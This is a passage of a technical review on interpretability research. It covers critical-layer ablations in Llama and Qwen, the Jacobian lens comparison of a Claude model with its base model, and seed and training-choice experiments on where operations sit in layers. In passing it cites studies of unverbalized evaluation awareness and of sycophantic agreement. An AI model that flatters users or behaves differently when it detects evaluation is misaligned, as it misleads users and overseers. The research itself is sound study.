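Nepal and colleagues suggest that the critical layers relate tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators, but they call this analysis exploratory. They are right to be cautious, because a large change in how tokens are grouped doesn't show what the layer computes, and trivia questions contain fewer kinds of token to regroup. The analysis does show that the model versions process the same text in a similar way.

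### Arithmetic within mathematics

A critical layer might be necessary for any part of solving a GSM8K problem: reading the question, choosing the calculations, doing them or writing up the result. The sample answers suggest that the critical layers are needed for doing the calculations. Asked how long Joy needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, the Qwen base model without layer 23 correctly decided to divide 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. The Llama base model without layer 15 also set up the problem correctly, but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

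Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic directly with 200 problems that have single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model didn't have to write out any steps. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still caused large drops, so the damage doesn't come only from small errors accumulating over a long text.

Other experiments suggest what Llama's two critical layers do. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) patched activations in the closely related Llama 3 8B while it answered word problems without written steps. The results place the choice of calculation at layers 13 and 14, the transfer of the numbers to the last token at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation itself at layer 18. This fits the separate ablations, since moving numbers between positions requires attention, while a calculation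 at one position can happen in an MLP. Yan's addition experiment also found attention unnecessary at that depth. However, Yan's results give layer 16 (counting from zero) a decisive role in the transfer, and Nepal and colleagues did not find that layer critical.

It is less clear which operation layer 23 handles in Qwen. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing it also caused a sharp rise in unmatched parentheses when the model wrote code, so the layer may serve both arithmetic and bracket matching, or something that both require. Summaries of news articles remained largely stable in all three models unless removing a layer disrupted text generation in general.

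### Side effects of zeroing

A layer can also seem critical because later layers depend on its usual output. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose layer 23 adds nearly the same large vector at every token. That vector would carry no information about the problem, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it could make them fail.

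Mean ablation would preserve that constant part, but even gentler interventions can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular methods, including one that only moves a vector along the difference between two averages, all produced activations outside the model's normal range.

The TriviaQA results are partial evidence against this objection, because if removing a layer broke everything above it, the model would also fail at trivia and produce incoherent text. But errors accumulate over the steps of a solution. If removing a layer lowered the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 70%, accuracy would fall by 68 percentage points on a problem with four calculations, but by only 28 points on a question that needs one fact. Equal damage per step could therefore produce roughly the contrast that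 Nepal and colleagues report. Factual recall may also survive because it has more alternative routes, as Hochman and colleagues found when they disabled the layers that usually process a subject.

Side effects of ablation could even explain why the same layers stay critical after post-training. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so if the base model's upper layers depend on a constant output from layer 23, they probably still do afterwards. The ablations are good evidence that post-training preserves a model's dependence on certain layers, but weaker evidence that it preserves the location of a particular operation.

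Which layers count as most important also depends on how they are ranked. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) lists layers 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31, but not 15 or 18, as the most important in Llama 3.1 8B under ablation.

### Retraining after layers are gone

The same layers may stay critical after post-training because other layers can't take over their function, or only because nothing in post-training forces them to. Shrestha and colleagues forced the issue by permanently removing layers and then fine-tuning the rest of the model on the intact model's answers. Fine-tuning all the remaining weights raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, down from 89.4% originally.

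A return to coherent writing may explain some of this recovery, but not the recovery on the single-digit test. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered accuracy on that test from 72.5% to 29%, averaged over three model families, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.1%. The remaining layers can evidently take over some of the removed layers' work. A public model with half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B still had serious arithmetic deficits after about 94 billion tokens of further training, though it also had far less capacity than the original.

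### Where the improvement happens

Nepal and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens the structure that pretraining created. Their ablations show which layers a model needs, but not which layers post-training improved. Song and colleagues tested this by exchanging weights between Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek-distilled version. In one layer of the distilled model at a time, they replaced the output projection, one of the layer's matrices, with the base model's. This lowered GSM8K accuracy by at most 0.06, and the losses came from replacements in early and middle layers. When they exchanged layers cumulatively, replacing just the first few lowered accuracy by up to 0.4. The gains from distillation therefore seem to depend on many layers, including early ones that the base model doesn't need specifically for mathematics.

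Attention heads also change more than the layer results suggest. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced circuits on competition mathematics before and after post-training, mainly in Qwen models. After distillation, the circuits kept all the MLPs and about two thirds of the attention heads from the base model's circuits, and gained many new heads, mostly in early and middle layers. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B added heads mainly in middle and late layers, while in a small Llama model the new heads were in early and middle layers. Reinforcement learning added only a few heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

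These circuits need cautious interpretation because Park and colleagues did not hold the prompts fixed. For both the base model and the reasoning model, the clean text was in the model's own answer style and the corrupted text was in the other's. The new heads may therefore partly reflect the change of text. Ablating these heads also gave inconsistent results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off a group of new heads lowered accuracy on the 30-problem 2024 AIME competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%. The effect was much clearer after supervised fine-tuning, where removing about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero.

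*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a lens-like measure, entropy, to track how uncertain the predictions are at each layer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in a version trained by reinforcement learning it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. Post-training can therefore delay confident predictions by several layers, although in other Qwen models ablation identifies the same critical layers before and after post-training.

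### Facts, dimensionality and neurons

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-controlled comparison for factual knowledge in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They gave base, supervised fine-tuned and fully post-trained models the same four examples, followed by a statement to judge, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then copied in hidden states from the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" to see which layers and positions could change the verdict from false to true. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base and post-trained versions' maps of these effects correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven datasets.

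The maps set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which removes small differences and probably raises the correlations. Individual cells still differed by up to half of the scale. However, the evidence for a stable location is strong, because the prompts were identical and the agreement also held for facts from the post-training data. The contents of the states did change. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that post-training adds new representations of the same knowledge.

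Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, compared changes in pretraining and post-training directly. For each layer, Kim counted how many independent directions are necessary to reconstruct the activations inside the MLP almost exactly. Let $d_\ell$ be this number and $D_\ell$ the width of the MLP. The spread across layers is then

$$\sigma_{99} = \text{std}_\ell\left(\frac{d_\ell}{D_\ell}\right)$$

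During OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, this spread rose and then fell by 53% from its peak. Instruction tuning and other post-training changed it by at most 10% in every model Kim tested except the DeepSeek-distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 26% lower than in the base model.

That exception shows that the measure is only loosely related to critical layers, because the same distilled model kept its critical layers at 15 and 18. A standard deviation also doesn't depend on order, so $\sigma_{99}$ would stay the same if post-training swapped the values of layers 10 and 20. The result supports the view that pretraining mostly determines how layers are organised, but it can't show that each layer keeps its role.

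Similar evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP consists of many "experts" and a router selects a few for each token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of their contribution to the output. Between successive pretraining checkpoints, the rankings had median correlations of 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE. During post-training, the medians were above 0.99 in both models studied, OLMoE and Instella.

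Most of the remaining change happened during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The median correlation across that step was 0.97 in OLMoE but only 0.85 in Instella, where fine-tuning changed the rankings more than either of the two preceding training stages did. The overall figure of 0.99 doesn't reflect this because it also includes later steps that changed almost nothing. The checkpoints are also unevenly spaced, so the correlations cover different amounts of training.

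Zhou and colleagues also found that the most important neurons differed between multiple-choice and free-text versions of similar material in six models. The sets overlapped by 35% on average between formats, compared with 61–67% between two samples in the same format. Some of the gap may arise because the formats used different datasets. All these rankings compare neurons within a layer, so they show which neurons a layer uses but don't show whether work moves from one layer to another.

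### Choosing layers for a new language

Fine-tuning experiments can also test where a model learns something new best. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese using 52,000 translated instructions. They trained only some of its 32 layers and froze the rest, starting from the front, the rear or both ends.

Which layers were useful to train depended on whether the model had to understand the new language or produce it. Training the first layers soon brought translation out of Javanese close to the level of full fine-tuning, but did little for translation into Javanese. Training the last ten layers mainly improved translation into Javanese. Training only the first four and last four layers gave nearly the same word-translation accuracy as training the whole model, while training only the middle eight left accuracy about as poor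 as with no training.

Salim and colleagues found the same pattern whether they updated the chosen layers' full weights or used LoRA, which they take as evidence that the division comes from the architecture. But both methods started from the same pretrained Llama 2, so the division could equally come from its pretraining. The front-layer runs also trained the embedding and the rear-layer runs also trained the output matrix, which may explain part of the contrast.

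## A base model and its chat version read with the Jacobian lens

Nepal and colleagues' ablations show that post-training leaves a model dependent on the same layers, but they don't show what those layers represent at each token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading these representations. They used it to compare a Claude model with its base model on the same text. The results show a clear effect of training, mostly on what the models represent at particular tokens. They provide much less evidence about whether anything moved to another layer.

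### The averaged effect of an activation

The logit lens applies the output step to an intermediate vector as if the later layers added nothing. The Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers would do with the vector. Suppose an experimenter changes $h_{\ell,p}$ very slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at position $p$ and at the positions after it. A Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in one coordinate of $h_{\ell,p}$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

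$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,p,\;p' \ge p,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right]$$

The lens then multiplies a vector by this matrix and applies the usual output step:

$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens. The tuned lens also has one matrix per layer, but its matrix comes from training on the model's predictions, while $J_\ell$ comes from the effects of small changes inside the model.

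The Jacobian averaged over prompts reflects what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, rather than how the model uses a concept in a single prompt. A word can therefore rank high in the lens long before the model outputs it, or even if the model never does. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours directions whose effects persist across layers, tokens and contexts.

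One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples is a two-step question whose answer is "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens shows only meaningless fragments until more than halfway up the network. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of depth onwards, which hides the intermediate steps. Training a lens to predict the output carries this risk. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see the intermediate steps.

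### An antonym and a sum

Their examples also include the antonym task. Asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). The lens shows "opposite" first, then the English word "big", and finally 大.

To test whether the model uses the English representation, they swapped it for another. The lens gives each token $t$ a direction $v_t$ in the residual stream. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$, let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and let $c = V^{\dagger}h$ be the two coordinates of the activation along these directions, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. The swap is

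$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. Exchanging "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 to 长 ("long"). The model therefore seems to find the antonym first and convert it to Chinese later. The swap applied to all token positions, however, so it doesn't show where in the prompt the antonym arose.

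An arithmetic example gives better evidence about depth. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 first ranked 21 highest at about 71% of depth. The next intermediate result, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked highest only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without the lens. They computed the difference between average activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. At least for this prompt, the lens shows each result at about the depth where the model uses it.

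### Three bands and their layer numbers

Gurnee and colleagues label layers by percentage of depth, so L38 is about layer 12 in a 32-layer model and L92 is about layer 29. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, which puts neighbouring samples about 4 points apart. This sampling could easily miss a shift of one layer.

Several measures divide the network into an early band up to about L38, a middle band from there to about L92, and a late band.

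| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the lens directions between layers | high within the band | high within the band | high within the band |
| How often the top lens words include the model's next token | almost never at first | slowly rising | steeply rising |
| How sharply a reading picks out a few words (kurtosis) | hardly at all | sharply | less sharply |
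| Whether the top word persists at nearby positions | about chance level | strongly | falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions fill | small | large | larger still |

They call the middle band a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that conscious information is available to many processes at once. In their account, this band holds concepts that the model can report and reason with, while the late band prepares the next token. This broadly resembles the later part of Lad and colleagues' four stages.

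The band covers more than half of the network, so an operation could move many layers and still stay inside it. The band's edges are also less sharp than they look from the layer numbers. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling exaggerates the sharpness and that the transition is more gradual in some models.

All five measures depend on the lens, which leaves the lower boundary uncertain. Early layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that the lens doesn't detect. The lens could miss them because its averaged Jacobian has to relate an early layer to the end of the network across many nonlinear steps. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

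### Mixing two countries

They therefore added a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

For each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay between the activations for the two unmixed countries:

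$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

The value is 1 for country A and 0 for country B. If A is France and B is China, a layer that passes on a 60% France mixture unchanged has a value near 0.6, and a layer where the mixture has resolved to France has a value near 1.

The test used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the value followed the mixture fairly smoothly. From about L38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold. This agrees with the lens measures, which is good evidence that something in the model changes around this depth.

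The change is spread across many layers, though. A more detailed analysis measured how much $\alpha$ had to increase for the value to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This width shrank steeply between about L21 and L42, so the sharpening began well before the supposed boundary. The test also provides no evidence about the upper boundary at L92, because the switch stays equally sharp above L38.

Gurnee and colleagues added the mixing test after an objection from outside the team, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, had read an earlier version and objected that it did not show the sudden, all-or-none entry of information that their theory predicts. The test result matched that prediction, but only for country names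 and at the position of the country itself.

### Naming a concept or avoiding it

The lens can also show whether an instruction changes which layers the model relies on. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. They then removed the lens direction for the implied answer, here "France", from one part of the middle band.

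| Layers where they removed the direction | Asked to name the concept | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| L38–54 | little change | the model names it about five times as often |
| L75–92 | the model names it less often | the model names it even less often |

The results cover 63 items that the model originally handled correctly under both instructions. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind from the early layers had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The model apparently needs the early representation of "France" to avoid naming France, but can name France without it.

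This is a prompt effect in a single model. The same early layers matter for one instruction and hardly matter for the other, although both sentences imply the same country. But the experiment doesn't show that recall moved to different layers, because the model may compute "France" in the same layers under both instructions and use the result differently.

Instructions also affect whether a concept appears in the lens output. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no character counts. When Claude had to report the length of a line, the lens showed number words at many positions in the same passage. Swapping these numbers changed the reported length but not the line breaks. The model used the length in both tasks, so information can be present even when it does not appear in the lens output.

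### The same text in both models

To compare the post-trained model with its base model, Gurnee and colleagues gave both the same conversations. In one, the user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose of the painkiller, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". They read the lens at the word "is", long before the assistant's reply, at the layer 58% of the way through the model.

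| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The post-trained model seems to assess the dose while still processing the user's message. The lens readings for the base model reflect only the immediate context and are the same for both doses.

The researchers used three small sets of prompts to test whether this difference is general. In nine prompts, the user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The researchers looked for "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". At each token, they took the median rank of these words over the middle band, then took the best value within the user's message and within the reply. The words ranked near the top in both models during the reply,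 but during the user's message they ranked much higher in the post-trained model than in the base model.

Ten prompts about hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, gave the same pattern for words like "danger" and "toxic". In seven prompts where the user asked the model to choose an item and keep it secret for now, the chosen item was likewise usually visible during the user's message only in the post-trained model.

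A plausible explanation is that the two models use the user's tokens differently. A base model must predict the user's next word at every position. Post-training rewards only the assistant's replies, so the chat model can use the user's tokens to prepare its reply. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it by varying the training.

The readings from the replies show that the lens can find the relevant words in the base model, so their absence on the user's tokens isn't just a general failure of the lens. But the base model might still represent the danger there in another form. In a separate experiment on Claude, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A probe for dangerous doses, fitted to the base model, would show whether post-training created the assessment or only made it readable as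 a word.

### Failing not to think of something

Another experiment found a difference between the models at tokens they wrote themselves. Each model had to copy a fixed sentence while not thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, and in both, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in nearly every trial.

Only the post-trained model regularly showed words that seem to comment on this failure. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's. "Damn" did so in 82% and 30%, respectively. Neither appeared in either model when told to think about the concept.

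Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model monitoring its own thoughts. They haven't shown that the failure causes the words, which could instead be a reaction to the instruction. This uncertainty matters little for the question of training effects, because the two models represent different things at the same tokens even with the same prompt and the same output.

The conditions still differ when the text is identical, because the post-trained model has seen far more conversations of this kind. In one test with role-playing prompts, "disclaimer" and "fictional" ranked high at the token "Assistant" in the post-trained model and never in the base model. That token marks the start of a reply, and post-training gives it special significance. Using the same text is still a better control than changing the prompt along with the model, which *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic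 agreement in language models* (2026) did for base Llama 3.1 8B.

### Whether the middle band moved

The base model comparison can't show whether the L38 to L92 band was at the same layers before post-training. Gurnee and colleagues report the measures that define the band only for post-trained models, and they read the base model over the same range. If the base model's own band ran from L29 to L83, these experiments could have given much the same results, because the two ranges share most of their layers.

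The scoring also removes information about depth, because a median over the whole band doesn't change if a word moves from L50 to L70 and stays visible for the same number of layers. In the notation $\mathcal{L}(\theta, f, p, m)$, the experiments show that changing the checkpoint $\theta$ affects whether a concept is readable at position $p$, but they don't compare the layer at which it first becomes readable.

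It is also unclear whether the base model had its own lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they applied the lens identically to both models, which could mean they repeated the fitting procedure or used the same matrices. Using one lens for both could make the base model's readings less accurate. The readings from the replies suggest that any error is modest, as does the small loss Belrose and colleagues found when they moved a tuned lens from LLaMA to Vicuna.

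In their discussion, Gurnee and colleagues go further and say that the structure is "present and load-bearing" in the base model. Dehaene and Naccache also treat the base model's workspace as established. The readings support the claim that the structure is present, since the lens finds meaningful words in the base model's middle layers. Showing that those representations are load-bearing requires changing them and observing the effect, and Gurnee and colleagues report no such intervention in the base model.

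A stable band would be consistent with the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found before and after post-training. Stability would be fairly easy to check because the mixing test doesn't need a lens. Running the test on the base model would show directly whether the change around L38 was there before post-training.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same range, 38–92% of depth, to a new model, where it covers layers 24 to 58 of the 63 layers for which the paper has a lens. Choosing the range in advance prevents the researchers from selecting the layers that give the best result. But reusing the range assumes that the band is at the same relative depth in a different model, even though critical layers for mathematics are at quite different depths in Llama and Qwen.

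### Replications in open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary with a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. His team fitted the lens on only 25 sequences and reproduced several of the findings. He found the swaps of intermediate concepts the most convincing evidence, because they change the model's answer, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't use those concepts.

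Nanda nevertheless sees the lens as a rough approximation to a model's working memory. It has directions only for single tokens, so it misses some concepts, and it sometimes shows concepts that are not there. Nanda considers it good for generating hypotheses but less suitable for confirming them. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of depth. The order of steps may therefore be harder to read from the lens in some models than in others.

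An informal test on GPT-2 was much less favourable. The test used the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to rank the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage.

The first result doesn't really contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who also found that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of Claude's layers. The test didn't look for the unspoken intermediate concepts that the lens is supposed to find. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, although the lens isn't trained to predict those either.

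The GPT-2 lens was fitted on 30 sequences at first and 150 in a second attempt, compared with 1,000 for Claude. The small sample is probably not the main reason the GPT-2 lens failed. In Claude, a lens fitted on 10 sequences still beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a related lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. The division between early and late layers was visible with a single sequence, and with 100 the pattern closely resembled the one from 1,000.

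The choice of tokens for the fit mattered more in GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did far better. GPT-2's activations are unusually large in a few dimensions, which may distort the average. Models this small may also lack a comparable middle band. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models and say they don't know how the structure depends on size.

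### Lenses for Olmo 3

Public models with saved checkpoints could help determine whether training moves the band. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 24 checkpoints of the base model from three stages of pretraining. For each checkpoint, it records how the lens matrix at layer 20 of 32 transforms the same 32 random directions. Full matrices are available only for the final base model, at 16 layers.

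The documentation includes a useful warning about comparing such lenses. Much of a Jacobian simply reflects the residual stream passing a vector on unchanged. For a direction $v$,

$$J_\ell^{\top} v = v + (J_\ell - I)^{\top} v$$

The first term is the same in every model. Because of it, the lenses of an untrained Olmo model and the trained one have a cosine similarity of 0.509. Subtracting $v$ before comparing them lowers the similarity to 0.008. Two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint with different sets of 25 documents have a similarity of 0.987, so a similarity that high between checkpoints would not be evidence of change.

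These files can show how the lens at one layer develops during pretraining, but they include no post-trained versions, and one layer isn't enough to show where a band begins or ends. Dalton (2026) studied Olmo 3's post-training in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, but used probes to look for the carries in addition problems. The probes were about equally accurate at every layer, both after supervised fine-tuning and in the final model, so they can't locate a band either. To find out whether the band moved, someone would have to fit separate lenses to the base and post-trained versions at nearly every layer and compare the boundaries.

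## Models trained with one choice changed

To show that a training choice determines which layer handles an operation, researchers have to train the same architecture twice from scratch, change only that choice, and check whether the operation ends up in a different layer. Comparing a base model with its chat version can show whether post-training moved the middle band, but not why the band formed at that depth. Comparing finished models from different developers can't show why either, because the models differ in too many ways at once.

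Write $\theta(c,s)$ for the checkpoint that results from training choice $c$ and random seed $s$, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data. The effect of the choice is then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(c_2,s), f, p, m\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(c_1,s), f, p, m\big)$$

The layer that handles an operation may also change with the random seed $s$ alone, so a convincing experiment needs several seeds for each training choice. Few studies come close. Conzelmann and colleagues trained a pair of models that differed only in their objective, but they compared how redundant the layers were and did not examine which layers handled a given operation.

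### Causal and masked models on an artificial grammar

Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar. A root symbol expands into $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and after $L$ levels the sequence has $d = s^L$ tokens. For example, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$ give eight tokens. The model receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the symbols at the levels above.

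Some of the models were causal, like GPT, and predicted the next token with attention only to earlier ones. Others were masked, and filled in hidden tokens with attention in both directions. Liu scored each layer on how much its attention patterns varied with the tokens' places in the grammar's tree. The table has the main scores for the six-layer models, counting layers from 0, on two tests. One used new combinations of known rules, and the other used sequences in which some rules were more or less frequent than in training.

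| Model and layer | New combinations | Changed rule frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, layer 0 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Causal, layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Causal, layers 2 and 3 | at most 0.08 | at most 0.08 |
| Masked, layers 2 and 3 | about 0.08 | about 0.08 |
| Masked, layer 5 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The highest scores are at opposite ends of the two models. Training produced these patterns, since the average score in both models rose from about 0.1 at the start to between 0.5 and 0.6 within 5,000 steps.

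The attention mask and the objective changed together, so it is less clear which of them made the difference. Liu favours the mask, arguing that a causal model has to extract the structure immediately from left-to-right input. But the last position in a causal model can attend to all the earlier tokens in every layer, so the model doesn't have to do this in layer 0. The objective is at least as plausible an explanation, because the masked models also had to identify the root symbol, a task that depends on the whole sequence and may suit a late layer. Training a causal model to fill in masked tokens would help separate the two explanations. Training a bidirectional model to predict the next token would not help, because it could read that token directly from its input.

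The score also measures where a layer attends, not what it contributes to the answer. Liu acknowledges that only interventions could establish a causal role, but still treats the matching scores of 0.51 as a sign that both models perform equally well. Attention scores don't measure performance. Liu reports no repeat runs with other seeds.

The causal model's scores also depend on the input. With the same weights, its leading layer is 1 for new combinations of rules and 0 for changed rule frequencies. The masked model's leading layer is 5 in both tests. If these scores are a fair guide to location, changing the training moved the leading layer by four or five layers, while changing the input moved it by one layer in the causal model and not at all in the masked model.

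### Seeds and the position of attention heads

Whether four or five layers is a large shift depends on how much the layer varies between models trained in the same way. The Pythia models can help measure this variation because several sizes come with nine additional training runs that differ only in their seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these models to study heads that attend to the previous token. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it.

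Trott tested four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), and the curves for different seeds of one size had an average correlation of 0.99. Their position varied more. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

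Choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word is closer to a semantic operation than attending to the previous token is. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and measured how much each head attended from "lamb" to the adjective. The head that did this most was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The timing again hardly varied, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

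These two results are not independent, because the adjective always came directly before the noun. In the standard Pythia-14M model, the head with the strongest attention to the adjective was mainly a previous-token head. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Disabling the attention of both heads reduced the match between the model's vectors for "lamb" and human judgements of meaning, and reduced it more than disabling two other heads in that layer did. The researchers did not repeat this ablation for the other seeds, so the evidence that the operation moves between layers 3 and 4 comes from attention alone.

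In Pythia-14M, changing the construction shifted the heads that attended to the clue by two or three layers, compared with one layer between seeds. When the clue was a verb, as in "polished the case" and "filed the case", these heads were mostly in layer 6. The evidence is again attention, and picking a sense from a verb may not be quite the same operation as picking it from an adjective. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott found heads in layers 1, 4 and 6 that attended to the clue whether it was an adjective, a verb or a noun. The layers involved may therefore change less between constructions in larger models.

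Judging by these results, a one-layer difference between two six-layer models could easily come from their seeds. The difference in Liu's experiment, between layer 0 or 1 and layer 5, is much larger than the differences between Pythia-14M seeds, though the Pythia models learned from ordinary text and were measured differently.

### Similar layer patterns with different contents

Another study found almost no variation between seeds. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained models with 14 layers and 254 million parameters and compared the layers within each model. Let $X_i$ be the matrix of layer $i$'s activations on a set of texts, with one row per text and each column centred on zero. The similarity of two layers is

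$$\text{CKA}(X_i,X_j) = \frac{\lVert X_i^{\top}X_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_i^{\top}X_i\rVert_F\,\lVert X_j^{\top}X_j\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the texts in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. Computing this for every pair of layers gives a map of which layers resemble each other. With ordinary pretraining on 10 billion tokens, the maps for three seeds had an average correlation of 0.9955.

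This is compatible with a head's function moving between layers from one seed to another, because the map averages over everything in a layer. Each of these layers has 16 attention heads and an MLP, so moving one head's function to the next layer may barely change the map. The map also doesn't measure what the layers represent. If layers 5 and 6 resemble each other closely in two models, their maps can agree even if one model computes antonyms in layer 5 and the other in layer 6. Models trained from different seeds could therefore share the broad stages that Lad and colleagues described but perform the same operation in different layers.

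Layers in the same position can also hold quite different representations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 six-layer models that differed only in their seed. The models learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing the cities' coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught them to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On test examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other.

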